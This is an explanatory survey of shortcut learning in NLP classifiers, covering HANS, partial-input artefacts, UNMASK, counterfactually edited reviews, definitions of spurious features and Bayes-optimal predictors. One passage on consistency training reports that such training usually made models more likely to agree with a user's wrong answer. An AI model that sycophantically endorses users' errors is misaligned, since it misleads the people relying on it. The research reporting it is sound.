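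McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI. One was BERT, which had been pretrained on a large body of unlabelled text and then fine-tuned on MultiNLI's labelled pairs. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's test set, but on HANS it answered "entailment" nearly every time. Depending on the heuristic, it was right on 95% to 99% of the pairs where the heuristic gives the correct answer and 4% to 16% of those where it doesn't. On the second kind of pair, none of the other three models exceeded 11% for any heuristic.

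BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It did better on some other constructions. For example, it got about half the pairs right when the hypothesis repeated a clause that followed a word like "if" or "unless".

People also find HANS sentences harder than MultiNLI's, but they make different mistakes from the models. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), which they would not have done if they had followed the heuristics.

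BERT probably already encoded the grammatical information it needed. Earlier tests had found that it handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore attribute much of its failure to MultiNLI, which provided little training signal for using that information in inference.

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested whether models could learn the right rule by adding 30,000 new pairs, built from the same templates as HANS, to the training set. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MultiNLI score barely changed (84.1% before, 84.4% after). The decomposable attention model, which ignores word order, still scored only 26% on the lexical-overlap pairs that are not entailed. So BERT could represent the right rule, but a model without word order could not.

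BERT might have memorised the templates, so the team repeated the experiment, leaving some of them out of the training data. BERT scored 100% on subject-object swaps when the added training examples contained none. But when the team left out entailed passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors", its accuracy on these fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still contained many passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses, and BERT seems to have learned a new shortcut from them, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

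Some of the improvement carried over to sentences unlike those in HANS. On a separate set of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, the added training raised BERT's accuracy on short non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%.

### Same training data, different rules

BERT's 0% on subject-object swaps came from a single training run, and another run might have given a very different result. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

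All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MultiNLI examples. On the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, their scores ranged from 5% to 55%, and on subject-object swaps from 0% to 66%. Their scores on the other five parts of HANS varied much less.

MultiNLI therefore does not determine which rule BERT learns, and testing on more MultiNLI examples can't reveal which one it has learned. Even the best runs scored only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. According to the paper, results varied between runs because many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and BERT has no strong built-in preference for those that respect grammar.

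Later work on the same 100 models supports this view. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' finding that the models that handle overlap well and those that handle it badly lie in separate basins of the loss. A basin is a region of weight settings with low loss, separated from other such regions by settings with higher loss. Once a training run has settled into the basin for the overlap heuristic, gradient descent is unlikely to move it out.

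### How later models score on HANS

More pretraining reduces reliance on the heuristics, at least for models fine-tuned on MultiNLI. RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT but was pretrained on far more text. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that RoBERTa averaged 74.5% on all of HANS over three runs, while BERT averaged 52.4%. The improvement was uneven. On examples where the heuristics fail, RoBERTa scored 81% for lexical overlap, 41% for constituents and 30% for subsequences, so it still followed the two narrower heuristics more often than not.

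Even a very large model can do poorly on HANS when it receives the task as a prompt. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion weights scored 51.6% with no worked examples in its prompt and 73.2% with several. Google's Gemma 3 1B, a more recent and much smaller model, scored 52.3%, according to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). These totals are hard to interpret because a model can score 50% either by always answering "entailment" or by guessing at random.

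Researchers still use HANS as a test. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses it to measure how much a fine-tuned Llama 2 model relies on the three heuristics. *Lost in Inference* (2024) tested Llama and Mistral models with up to 405 billion weights and found that HANS still distinguished stronger models from weaker ones.

### Do models ignore the premise?

HANS shows that models can ignore grammar when the two sentences share their words, but not that they ignore the premise altogether, as a hypothesis-only classifier must. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that researchers had been too quick to assume that models ignore the premise.

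They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI, where it scored 91% with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone. They then picked test examples that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artefacts. They rewrote each premise by hand so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. In one case, the hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise had her walking the ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. The new premise put her on the ox's back in the Sahara, which makes it true.

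They edited 50 examples for each of the six possible changes of label, and a second person labelled the results without seeing the intended answers. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep giving the old label and score close to zero. RoBERTa's accuracy on the new labels was much higher:

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
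| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%. A word-based classifier that saw both sentences scored only 16%, so matching individual words was not enough to pass the test.

An artefact may explain the 42%. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to include an extra detail or reason, which could have kept RoBERTa from labelling them as entailed even when the new premise supported them. But the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, and these hypotheses may simply be harder to infer because every detail must be confirmed.

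Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the premise, but does not prove that it is. They accept that artefacts can lead models to learn faulty heuristics. Their results are also compatible with a model that reads the premise and gives some weight to artefacts.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the idea in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* to apply it to more models and tasks. They took examples that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one drawn at random from the dataset. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. They measured the model's attentiveness as the share of answers that changed.

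Attentiveness depended mostly on the dataset. Twelve fine-tuned models scored between 46.9% and 81.8% on MultiNLI. The smaller version of RoBERTa scored 73.4%, so it kept its original answer about a quarter of the time even though the premise had become irrelevant. On RTE, an older inference dataset with weaker artefacts, the models that had learned the task scored between 97% and 100%. In five of the six model families, the larger version scored lower on MultiNLI than the smaller one.

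Strong artefacts did not always produce inattentive models. Models do well on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, with only part of the input, yet those trained on the full input scored above 97% for attentiveness. Weak artefacts predicted model behaviour more reliably, since nearly all models trained on datasets where partial input gave little advantage were attentive.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Srikanth and Rudinger tested SNLI. Elazar and colleagues had to leave it out because its captions are so similar that only 70% of a sample of randomly paired sentences were actually neutral. Their random premises also make the test easier in one respect, because they share few words with the hypothesis. A model that follows the overlap heuristic would therefore change its answer and appear attentive to the premise, but still fail HANS.

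This limitation also affects the remedy that Elazar and colleagues tried. They added randomly paired sentences labelled "neutral" to the training data, which raised the attentiveness of T5-large, a mid-sized language model, from 71.5% to 99.7% without changing its MultiNLI accuracy of 89.3%. T5-large may have learned to use the premise, or to label sentence pairs with no words in common as neutral.

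A related test on newer models deletes words instead of replacing sentences. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns from MultiNLI examples and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. GPT-4o kept 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49%, Grok 4.7 43% and Mistral Large 3 36%. Without nouns, a reader often can't tell who or what a sentence is about, so the models must be using the remaining words. Some of those words will be artefacts such as negation, but the verbs and adjectives can also give real evidence about the label.

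### Editing the cues out

The most direct test is to edit a cue out of an example without changing the correct label. UNMASK automates this in four stages.

In the first stage, GPT-4o reads batches of unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns that might be shortcuts, writing each as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. The second stage removes duplicates and faulty code, then tests whether each remaining pattern is associated with a label. The association must appear in two separate portions of the data. For MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the removal of duplicates and faulty code. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten that ranked highest on a combination of strength, frequency and precision.

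The third stage tests whether a model uses each pattern. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the rewritten pair without seeing the intended answer. The pipeline then measures how far the tested model's probability for the associated label has fallen. A pattern counts as used if the average fall is statistically significant and larger than three percentage points. The fourth stage retrains the model using the confirmed patterns.

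The table gives the results for BERT and RoBERTa. The odds ratio measures how strongly a cue is associated with its label. It is the odds of the label when the cue is present divided by the odds when the cue is absent.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Average fall for BERT (points) | Models that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | Both |
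| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
| A word such as "never" or "nothing" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 8.6 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | BERT |
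| "There" or a form of "be" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six, and these results held in all three training runs of each model. Both models used word overlap, negation and length, the cues that earlier researchers had found by hand. The odds ratios predicted poorly which cues mattered. Word overlap had some of the lowest ratios in the table and the largest effects, possibly because it is so common (88.5% of entailments share more than two words with their premise).

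The cue with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both models, and Ravuru and Srivastava present it as a correlation that the models don't use. The evidence for that is thin, because BERT's average fall of 7.4 points was about as large as for several cues that passed. The test used only 27 edited examples, and they estimate that it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. RoBERTa's other three failures are more convincing, because its probabilities moved by less than three points in every run.

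The sizes of the falls are also uncertain. When an example contained several cues, GPT-4o removed them together, so each figure is an upper limit on the effect of that cue. A human reviewer also judged that 5 of 50 edited inference examples no longer clearly had their original label, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". If a tenth of the labels did change, even a perfect model's average probability for the old label would fall by up to ten points. Editing errors can't easily explain the whole pattern, though, since the same edited examples barely affected RoBERTa on three cues that affected BERT.

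### What happened when the cues were used for retraining

The fourth stage gives further evidence, because a model that relies on these cues should do better on HANS once retraining makes them less useful. The most effective method paired the main model with a small one that was given only the cues, so the main model had little to gain from learning what the small one already predicted. Combined with reweighting the examples, this raised BERT's HANS score from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT lost at most 1.2 points on MultiNLI.

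Reducing a model's response to the edits did not reliably improve its HANS score. Fine-tuning BERT on groups balanced for the cues cut its response by 62%, but its HANS score rose only to 56.8%, so a model can depend less on overlap without getting much better at grammar. The paired method without reweighting cut the response by 52%, with large differences between runs, and reached 63.8% on HANS.

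Ravuru and Srivastava also applied UNMASK to CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Most of the cues it found were mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by more than 40 points. Retraining only the last layer on balanced groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% that earlier researchers achieved with hand-labelled groups.

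The largest effect in CivilComments, 67 points, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so most people would not call this a shortcut. The editing test shows whether a model uses a cue, but people still have to decide whether the cue belongs to the task.

Film reviews gave the opposite result. UNMASK found ten groups of words in each of two sentiment datasets, IMDB and SST-2, with average odds ratios of about five. Eight groups in IMDB and five in SST-2 had enough examples to test, and BERT used none of them by the test's standard. Its average probability moved by less than one point. Retraining on the IMDB cues with the two main methods did not improve accuracy, which was 92.1% before and between 91.9% and 92.0% after.

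Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, reasoning that words such as "excellent" and "terrible" express the sentiment the model has to detect. That can't be the full explanation, since insults express toxicity and removing them had a very large effect. But a review usually conveys its sentiment in several ways, and each edit had to preserve that sentiment, so BERT could probably still detect it from the remaining words. The result, which comes from a single training run, suggests that BERT does not depend on any one of these groups of words. It leaves open whether other words in reviews, such as the names of actors or genres, act as shortcuts.

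## Which words are shortcuts in sentiment classification?

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text, such as a film review, expresses a positive or negative opinion. Shortcuts are harder to define here than in language inference because single words are often real evidence. A review that contains "amazing" is probably positive, and a human reader would rely on that word too. A director's name can also predict the label, but it doesn't express an opinion about the film. UNMASK found no cues in film reviews that BERT exploited, which left open whether names and genres act as shortcuts.

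### Rewriting reviews to flip their sentiment

One way to find out which words carry a review's sentiment is to have people reverse that sentiment. For *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite 2,500 film reviews from the IMDb dataset. Each new version had to express the opposite opinion, remain coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of 3 stars to 8. Another put quotation marks around words of praise to make them sarcastic. The film, its cast and its genre usually stayed the same.

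The researchers then trained several models on about 1,700 original reviews, on the edited versions of those reviews, or on both. The linear classifier in the table gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. The recurrent network processes the words in order, both forwards and backwards.

| Model | Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
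| Linear classifier | Original | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Linear classifier | Edited | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| Linear classifier | Both | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Recurrent network | Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Recurrent network | Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Recurrent network | Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |
| BERT | Original | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT | Edited | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| BERT | Both | 88.5% | 95.1% |

Doubling the amount of data doesn't explain the improvement from training on both sets. When the recurrent network was trained on twice as many original reviews and no edited ones, it scored only 59.6% on the edited reviews. With 19,000 originals, it scored 68.0%. BERT lost much less accuracy than the other models, perhaps because its pretraining text contained many passages in which the spurious patterns did not hold.

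The linear classifier's weights suggest why it failed. "Romantic" and "life" were among its strongest signs of a positive review, and "horror" and "script" among its strongest signs of a negative one. Suppose that most reviews containing "horror" are negative. A worker who makes such a review positive has no reason to remove the word, so in the edited set "horror" appears mostly in positive reviews. The edited reviews are therefore a harsh test, because genre words point to the wrong label. When the training set contains both versions of each review, "horror" occurs equally often with each label, so it no longer helps predict the label.

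That account is slightly too simple, because some words that look irrelevant do help to express an opinion. Kaushik and colleagues write that workers never edited the seemingly irrelevant words on their list, which include "even" and "minutes". But by their own counts, "even" was among the ten words that workers most often removed to make a review positive, and one worker made a review negative by adding that there was no reason to watch past the first 10 minutes.

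The edits also introduced artefacts. BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Workers often inserted the same plain words, such as "great", "best" and "amazing", which may be why models learned more easily from edited reviews than from originals and classified more of them correctly. Some of the fall in accuracy between the two sets may come from this difference in style.

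Results on unedited reviews are more reassuring. On Amazon product reviews, the recurrent network scored 82.7% after training on both versions and 65.9% after training on the same number of originals. BERT scored 85.1% and 80.0% respectively. Both models also improved on Yelp reviews and tweets. The plainer vocabulary of the edits might explain part of this gain, but the models had clearly learned something that applied beyond the edited film reviews.

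### Finding the spurious words by matching sentences

Rewriting thousands of reviews is expensive, so Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, looked instead for pairs of existing sentences that differ in little more than one word. They first trained a linear classifier on single sentences from film reviews and picked out the 366 words with the largest weights. The positive words included "spielberg" (the director Steven Spielberg), and the negative words included "seagal" (the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal), which had a larger weight than "failure".

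For each sentence containing one of these words, they deleted the word and searched for the sentence with the most similar context that did not contain it. They judged similarity by BERT's internal representation of the five words on either side. With labels of $1$ for positive and $-1$ for negative, the estimated effect of a word $w$ is the average difference in label across the $N$ matched pairs:

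$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s \,:\, w \in s} (y_s - y_{s^*}),$$

where $s$ is a sentence containing $w$ and $s^*$ is its match. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive sentence, and its match, with "rare" in place of "refreshing", came from a negative one. That pair contributes 2 to the sum. A positive sentence about the direction of "spielberg" matched another positive sentence about the direction of "kevin", which contributes 0. If most of a word's pairs look like the second one, the word is probably spurious.

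Many sentences have no close match, so the average alone is unreliable. Wang and Culotta therefore had people label some of the words as genuine or spurious, and trained a second classifier to predict these labels from the estimated effect, the closeness of the matches and similar information. Its AUC was 0.776 for film reviews and 0.657 for reviews of Kindle books, where guessing would give 0.5. This is useful but far from perfect. The method still relies on human judgement, both to train the classifier and to check its predictions, and extends people's decisions about which words are spurious to more words.

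Removing the words most likely to be spurious improved the AUC by up to 20% on the minority group of film-review sentences, such as negative ones that mention Spielberg. It reduced the AUC by about 20% on the majority group. The majority group was larger, so performance on the two groups combined gradually declined. Names therefore act as shortcuts, at least for a linear classifier, and they help on ordinary test data.

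The same researchers used matching to automate the rewriting in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020). In the Kindle reviews they used, "free" predicted a negative opinion because people often complained about free books. A program took sentences such as "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", replaced "boring" with "interesting" and reversed the label, so that "free" also appeared in a positive example. The program identified words like "boring" by finding a sentence with the opposite label and an almost identical context. Adding the generated examples to the training data raised accuracy on human-edited reviews by 12 to 25 percentage points.

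Larger models also give weight to words that don't obviously express opinions. *CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) identifies the five words in each text that most influenced the classifications of each of four pretrained models. In SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, between 35% and 68% of these words were nouns, depending on the model. This only hints at shortcuts, since some nouns, such as "masterpiece", express an opinion. The most influential words also differed between models. By one measure, all four had a top-five word in common in 27% of the SST-2 texts and 9% of the longer IMDb reviews. A list of one model's shortcuts may therefore be a poor guide to another's.

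### Is every correlation with a single word spurious?

Kaushik and colleagues and Wang and Culotta take it for granted that "amazing" is genuine evidence and "Spielberg" is not. Gardner and colleagues, whose model of biased writing also assumes that no word favours a label in unbiased data, reject this distinction. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature $x_i$ gives any information about the label $y$. With two labels,

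$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

"Competency Problems" (Gardner et al., 2021) argues that no single word should indicate the label by itself in a language understanding task, so any correlation between one word and the label is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and positive reviews. "Amazing" can appear in a negated sentence, a sarcastic one or a metaphor, and a competent reader works out the meaning from the combination of words. On this view, the correlation reflects how often reviewers use "amazing" in each way, and a model can exploit it without understanding any sentence.

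Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful if the only goal is to classify reviews accurately. But they are concerned with testing and teaching language understanding, and a model should not be able to pass a test of understanding by adding up word counts.

By Gardner and colleagues' definition, edited reviews can still contain artefacts. Under strong simplifying assumptions, they prove that small edits remove single-word correlations from biased data only if about half of the edits change the label or, impractically, if the edits change every feature. In an earlier set of edited IMDb reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited texts had single-word correlations about as strong as the originals. If a writer replaces "terrible" with "amazing" and the label always flips, "amazing" still correlates with positive reviews. Gardner and colleagues count this correlation as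 a remaining artefact, while Kaushik and colleagues consider it evidence that a model should learn to use.

### Words that predict the label and words that change it

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) argues that this definition combines two properties that don't always occur together. A word is informative if knowing that it is present changes the probability of the label. The label is invariant to a word if replacing that word with another would not change the label.

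He shows the difference with a toy dataset of restaurant reviews, half about pizza and half about sushi. Half of them are positive. The probability that a review is about pizza and positive is $(1+\alpha)/4$, and the probability that it is about pizza and negative is $(1-\alpha)/4$. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is therefore

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{pizza}) = \frac{(1+\alpha)/4}{(1+\alpha)/4 + (1-\alpha)/4} = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}.$$

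If $\alpha = 0.6$, this comes to 80%, so "pizza" is informative about the label. But "the sushi was delicious" is just as positive as "the pizza was delicious". Because changing the food doesn't change the label, the correlation between "pizza" and the label is spurious in the usual sense.

"Delicious" is informative for a different reason. Suppose that a share $\beta_+$ of positive reviews use plain praise ("was delicious"), while the rest negate a criticism ("wasn't disappointing"). Likewise, a share $\beta_-$ of negative reviews use plain criticism, and the rest negate praise ("wasn't delicious"). Then

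$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{praising adjective}) = \frac{\beta_+}{\beta_+ + (1-\beta_-)}.$$

If 90% of reviews of each kind are plain, the result is $0.9/(0.9+0.1) = 0.9$. "Delicious" predicts a positive review because people don't negate most of their sentences, even if nobody is biased. The adjective and the negation would both be uninformative only if $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ were both 0.5, meaning that writers negated half their adjectives. A larger grammar would have many more such conditions, and real language almost never meets them all.

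Even in that perfectly balanced dataset, changing "was" to "wasn't" would reverse the sentiment, although neither word would predict the label by itself. So a word can affect the label without predicting it. Eisenstein concludes that the correlations to remove are the opposite cases, where a word predicts the label but changing the word would not change the label.

Eisenstein also gives a practical reason for treating words like "pizza" differently from words like "amazing". Word frequencies vary between settings more readily than meanings do. It is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers for whom "amazing" means bad. Eisenstein grants Gardner and colleagues that even "delicious" is not entirely safe, because a model that relies on negation being rare will do badly wherever it is common. But separating the two cases requires knowing which changes to a text would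 alter its sentiment, which cannot be learned from counts of words and labels.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Dividing words into genuine and spurious doesn't adequately account for negation. A model that labels every review containing "not" as negative is using a shortcut, but it still needs the word to interpret "not good" correctly. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes such words with two probabilities, each averaged over the contexts in which the word might appear.

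The probability of necessity (PN) concerns texts that contain the word and have the label. It is the probability that the label would change if another word that fits the context took its place. The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns texts that have neither the word nor the label, and is the probability that putting the word in would produce the label. Writing $Y(X_i = x_i)$ for the label a text would have if its $i$-th word were $x_i$, and leaving the context out of the notation,

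$$\mathrm{PN} = p\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i,\, Y = y\big),$$

$$\mathrm{PS} = p\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i,\, Y \neq y\big).$$

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as $1 - \mathrm{PS}$. Features with low PS and low PN are irrelevant, and a model should ignore them. Features with low PS and high PN are necessary but not sufficient, and a model should use them together with their context. The table applies the three accounts to an opinion word, a negation and a name.

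| Word | Gardner and colleagues | Eisenstein | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing" | Spurious, because it predicts a positive label | Genuine, because changing it can change the label | Spurious to the extent that context can reverse it |
| "Not" | Spurious if it predicts either label | Genuine, even if it predicts neither label | Necessary but not sufficient |
| "Spielberg" | Spurious, for the same reason as "amazing" | Spurious, because it predicts the label without affecting it | Irrelevant |

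Only the name is spurious on all three accounts, and even that can depend on context. If a review compares a film to *Titanic*, for example, replacing that title with the title of a bad film would change the sentiment.

PN and PS are also hard to apply to "amazing", but for a different reason. Replacing one word in a long, enthusiastic review usually leaves it positive, and adding one to a long, hostile review usually leaves it negative. Taken literally, PN and PS would therefore both be low for "amazing" in such reviews, which would class it with the irrelevant words. It makes more sense to apply PN and PS to a sentence or a group of words, at least for texts as long as IMDb reviews.

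The distinction between irrelevant and necessary features has practical consequences. Joshi and colleagues tested it on language inference. Their irrelevant cue was two exclamation marks added to some MultiNLI hypotheses, mostly neutral ones, and their necessary cue was the word overlap between premise and hypothesis. They trained RoBERTa on data in which neither cue predicted the label, then removed each cue from the model's internal representations. Removing the exclamation marks had little effect on accuracy, but removing word overlap reduced it sharply. A model needs information about which words the two sentences share, even though overlap alone doesn't determine the label.

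Reliance on necessary cues is also harder to test. You can swap one director's name for another and check that the prediction stays the same, but swapping "not" for "also" should change it. To find out whether a model relies on "not" alone, you have to keep "not" and change the words around it, and the model may then fail because of the new words. Joshi and colleagues found this problem with HANS. A RoBERTa model got 56.2% of its non-entailed pairs right, but 93.6% of the non-entailed pairs with high word overlap in MultiNLI. They attribute the difference to grammar in HANS that is rare in MultiNLI. But the MultiNLI pairs may also be too easy, since negation indicates the answer in many such pairs.

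These definitions serve different purposes. Gardner and colleagues' definition sets a demanding standard for a test of language understanding, and anyone can check it by counting. But it is too broad as a guide to what a sentiment classifier should ignore, because it puts "amazing" and "Spielberg" in the same category. For that purpose, it is more useful to ask how changing the word would affect the label, although answering takes human judgement.

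### A shortcut built into restaurant reviews

When researchers create the correlation themselves, they know which cue is the shortcut. Several teams have done this with CEBaB, a dataset based on 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. According to *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), workers edited these reviews to change what they said about food, service, noise or ambiance, which produced 15,089 texts. Five people rated the sentiment of each text. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) selected reviews so that mentioning food had a correlation of 0.72 with the rating in training but not in deployment. A standard classifier's accuracy was 0.64, compared with 0.85 with the original dataset.

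In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) made mentions of ambiance a perfect predictor of sentiment by keeping only positive reviews that mention it and negative reviews that don't. They then fine-tuned open language models with 7 to 70 billion weights on 2,019 of these reviews to rate sentiment from 0 to 4. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) had earlier used a similar correlation and stated it explicitly in the training prompts.

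The test set consisted of 4,279 reviews in which the link was reversed. On average, the models followed the ambiance cue in 40.3% of them. A model that relied only on this cue would have followed it every time, so these models also used other evidence, although their training data didn't require them to. The figure may somewhat overestimate how often training produces the shortcut, because Africa and Mani excluded runs in which the models had not learned it.

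Africa and Mani then gave the models consistency training, which developers often use to make answers more reliable. This trains a model to give consistent answers, for example by having it answer a question several times and training it on the answer it was most confident in. It usually needs no human labels. They tried seven versions, and reliance on the cue fell in 86 of 173 runs, about half. The same methods had clear effects on other faults, and usually made models more likely to agree with a user's wrong answer.

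The reviews used for the further training probably came from the same filtered set, which would help explain the lack of a consistent effect. In those reviews, the ambiance cue and the real sentiment lead to the same answer, so a model's predictions can agree perfectly with one another whichever it uses.

Two of the seven methods use consistency training, which trains a model to respond the same way to a prompt with and without a misleading addition. The method that compares outputs lowered reliance on the ambiance cue by 13.2 percentage points on average, and the one that compares internal activations raised it by 9.5 points, but neither result was statistically significant. In the largest models, which have 70 billion parameters, reliance fell in nine of ten runs, with an average drop of 25.5 points across all ten. Those runs covered only two closely related models, with one random seed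 each, so they are weak evidence that consistency training removes shortcuts in larger models generally.

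## Is the correlation in the data enough to explain a shortcut?

The ambiance cue predicted every training label in the restaurant reviews, but the models trained on them usually didn't follow it when it conflicted with the sentiment. The strength of a correlation therefore doesn't determine how much a model relies on it. In many datasets, though, a shortcut improves predictions, and that may be enough to explain why a network uses it.

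### When the best predictor uses the shortcut

The Bayes-optimal predictor for a training distribution gives the true probability of each label for every input, which minimises expected cross-entropy loss. A flexible enough network would learn this predictor if it had unlimited data and training found the lowest possible loss. If the predictor uses a shortcut, the network would use it too, and neither the architecture nor gradient descent would be the cause.

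The rule can depend on a shortcut when the intended feature is noisy. Suppose the labels $+1$ and $-1$ are equally common. The intended feature $c$ matches the label in 80% of examples, and the shortcut $s$ matches it in 90%. Given the label, the two features' errors are independent. Multiplying the probabilities gives the frequency of each of the four kinds of example, defined by whether $c$ and $s$ match the label.

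| Intended feature | Shortcut | Share of training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72% |
| Wrong | Right | 18% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% |

The two features disagree in 26% of examples, and the shortcut is right in 69% of those (18 out of 26). The best rule therefore follows the shortcut whenever they disagree. With each feature written as $+1$ or $-1$, the log-odds of the label are

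$$\log\frac{P(y=+1 \mid c, s)}{P(y=-1 \mid c, s)} = c\,\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} + s\,\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 1.39\,c + 2.20\,s.$$

This sum always has the same sign as $s$, so the rule is right in 90% of training examples, the same as the shortcut alone. The intended feature affects only the rule's confidence, which is 97% when the features agree and 69% when they don't. Using it reduces the average loss from 0.33 to 0.25.

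Now suppose the shortcut becomes uninformative, matching the label only half the time. The rule's accuracy falls to 50%, while a rule based on the intended feature alone would still score 80%. As with biased writing, more training data from the original source wouldn't help.

Weaker shortcuts can have the same effect in combination. Two shortcuts that are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, contribute 0.85 each to the log-odds. When both point to the same label, their total of about 1.7 exceeds the intended feature's 1.39.

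*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced an image version of this problem called Colored MNIST. The task is to classify handwritten digits as 0–4 or 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. The digit's colour, red or green, matches the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another and 10% of the test set. An ordinarily trained network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test set, while one that saw only greyscale images scored 73.0% on the test set. Using colour alone would give about 85% in training, slightly below the first network's score, so that network probably memorised some of the wrong labels.

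*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduced Colored MNIST to two binary features, much like the worked example. The rule with the lowest squared error on the training data always followed the colour and was wrong 90% of the time once the correlation reversed.

The chest X-rays fit this explanation well. Pneumonia isn't always clear from an image, so it helps to know which hospital the image came from. The explanation may also apply to some extent to language inference, since a telltale word in an ambiguous pair may indicate which label the writer had in mind. Both cases fit the definition by Tanaka and colleagues, because the shortcut adds information.

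### When the intended feature is perfect

In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, as shape did for the stars and moons, so the Bayes-optimal predictor ignores the background. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that the same is true of predicting hair colour in CelebA. A network could reach zero loss on either task with the intended feature alone, and would then do equally well on every group. But the ordinary networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained did better on some groups than on others.

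Very simple models also fail this way. Puli and colleagues reproduced the problem in a linear model that had a perfect feature available, and attributed it to a preference for large margins. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found similar failures in linear classifiers on tasks easy enough that one would expect them to succeed.

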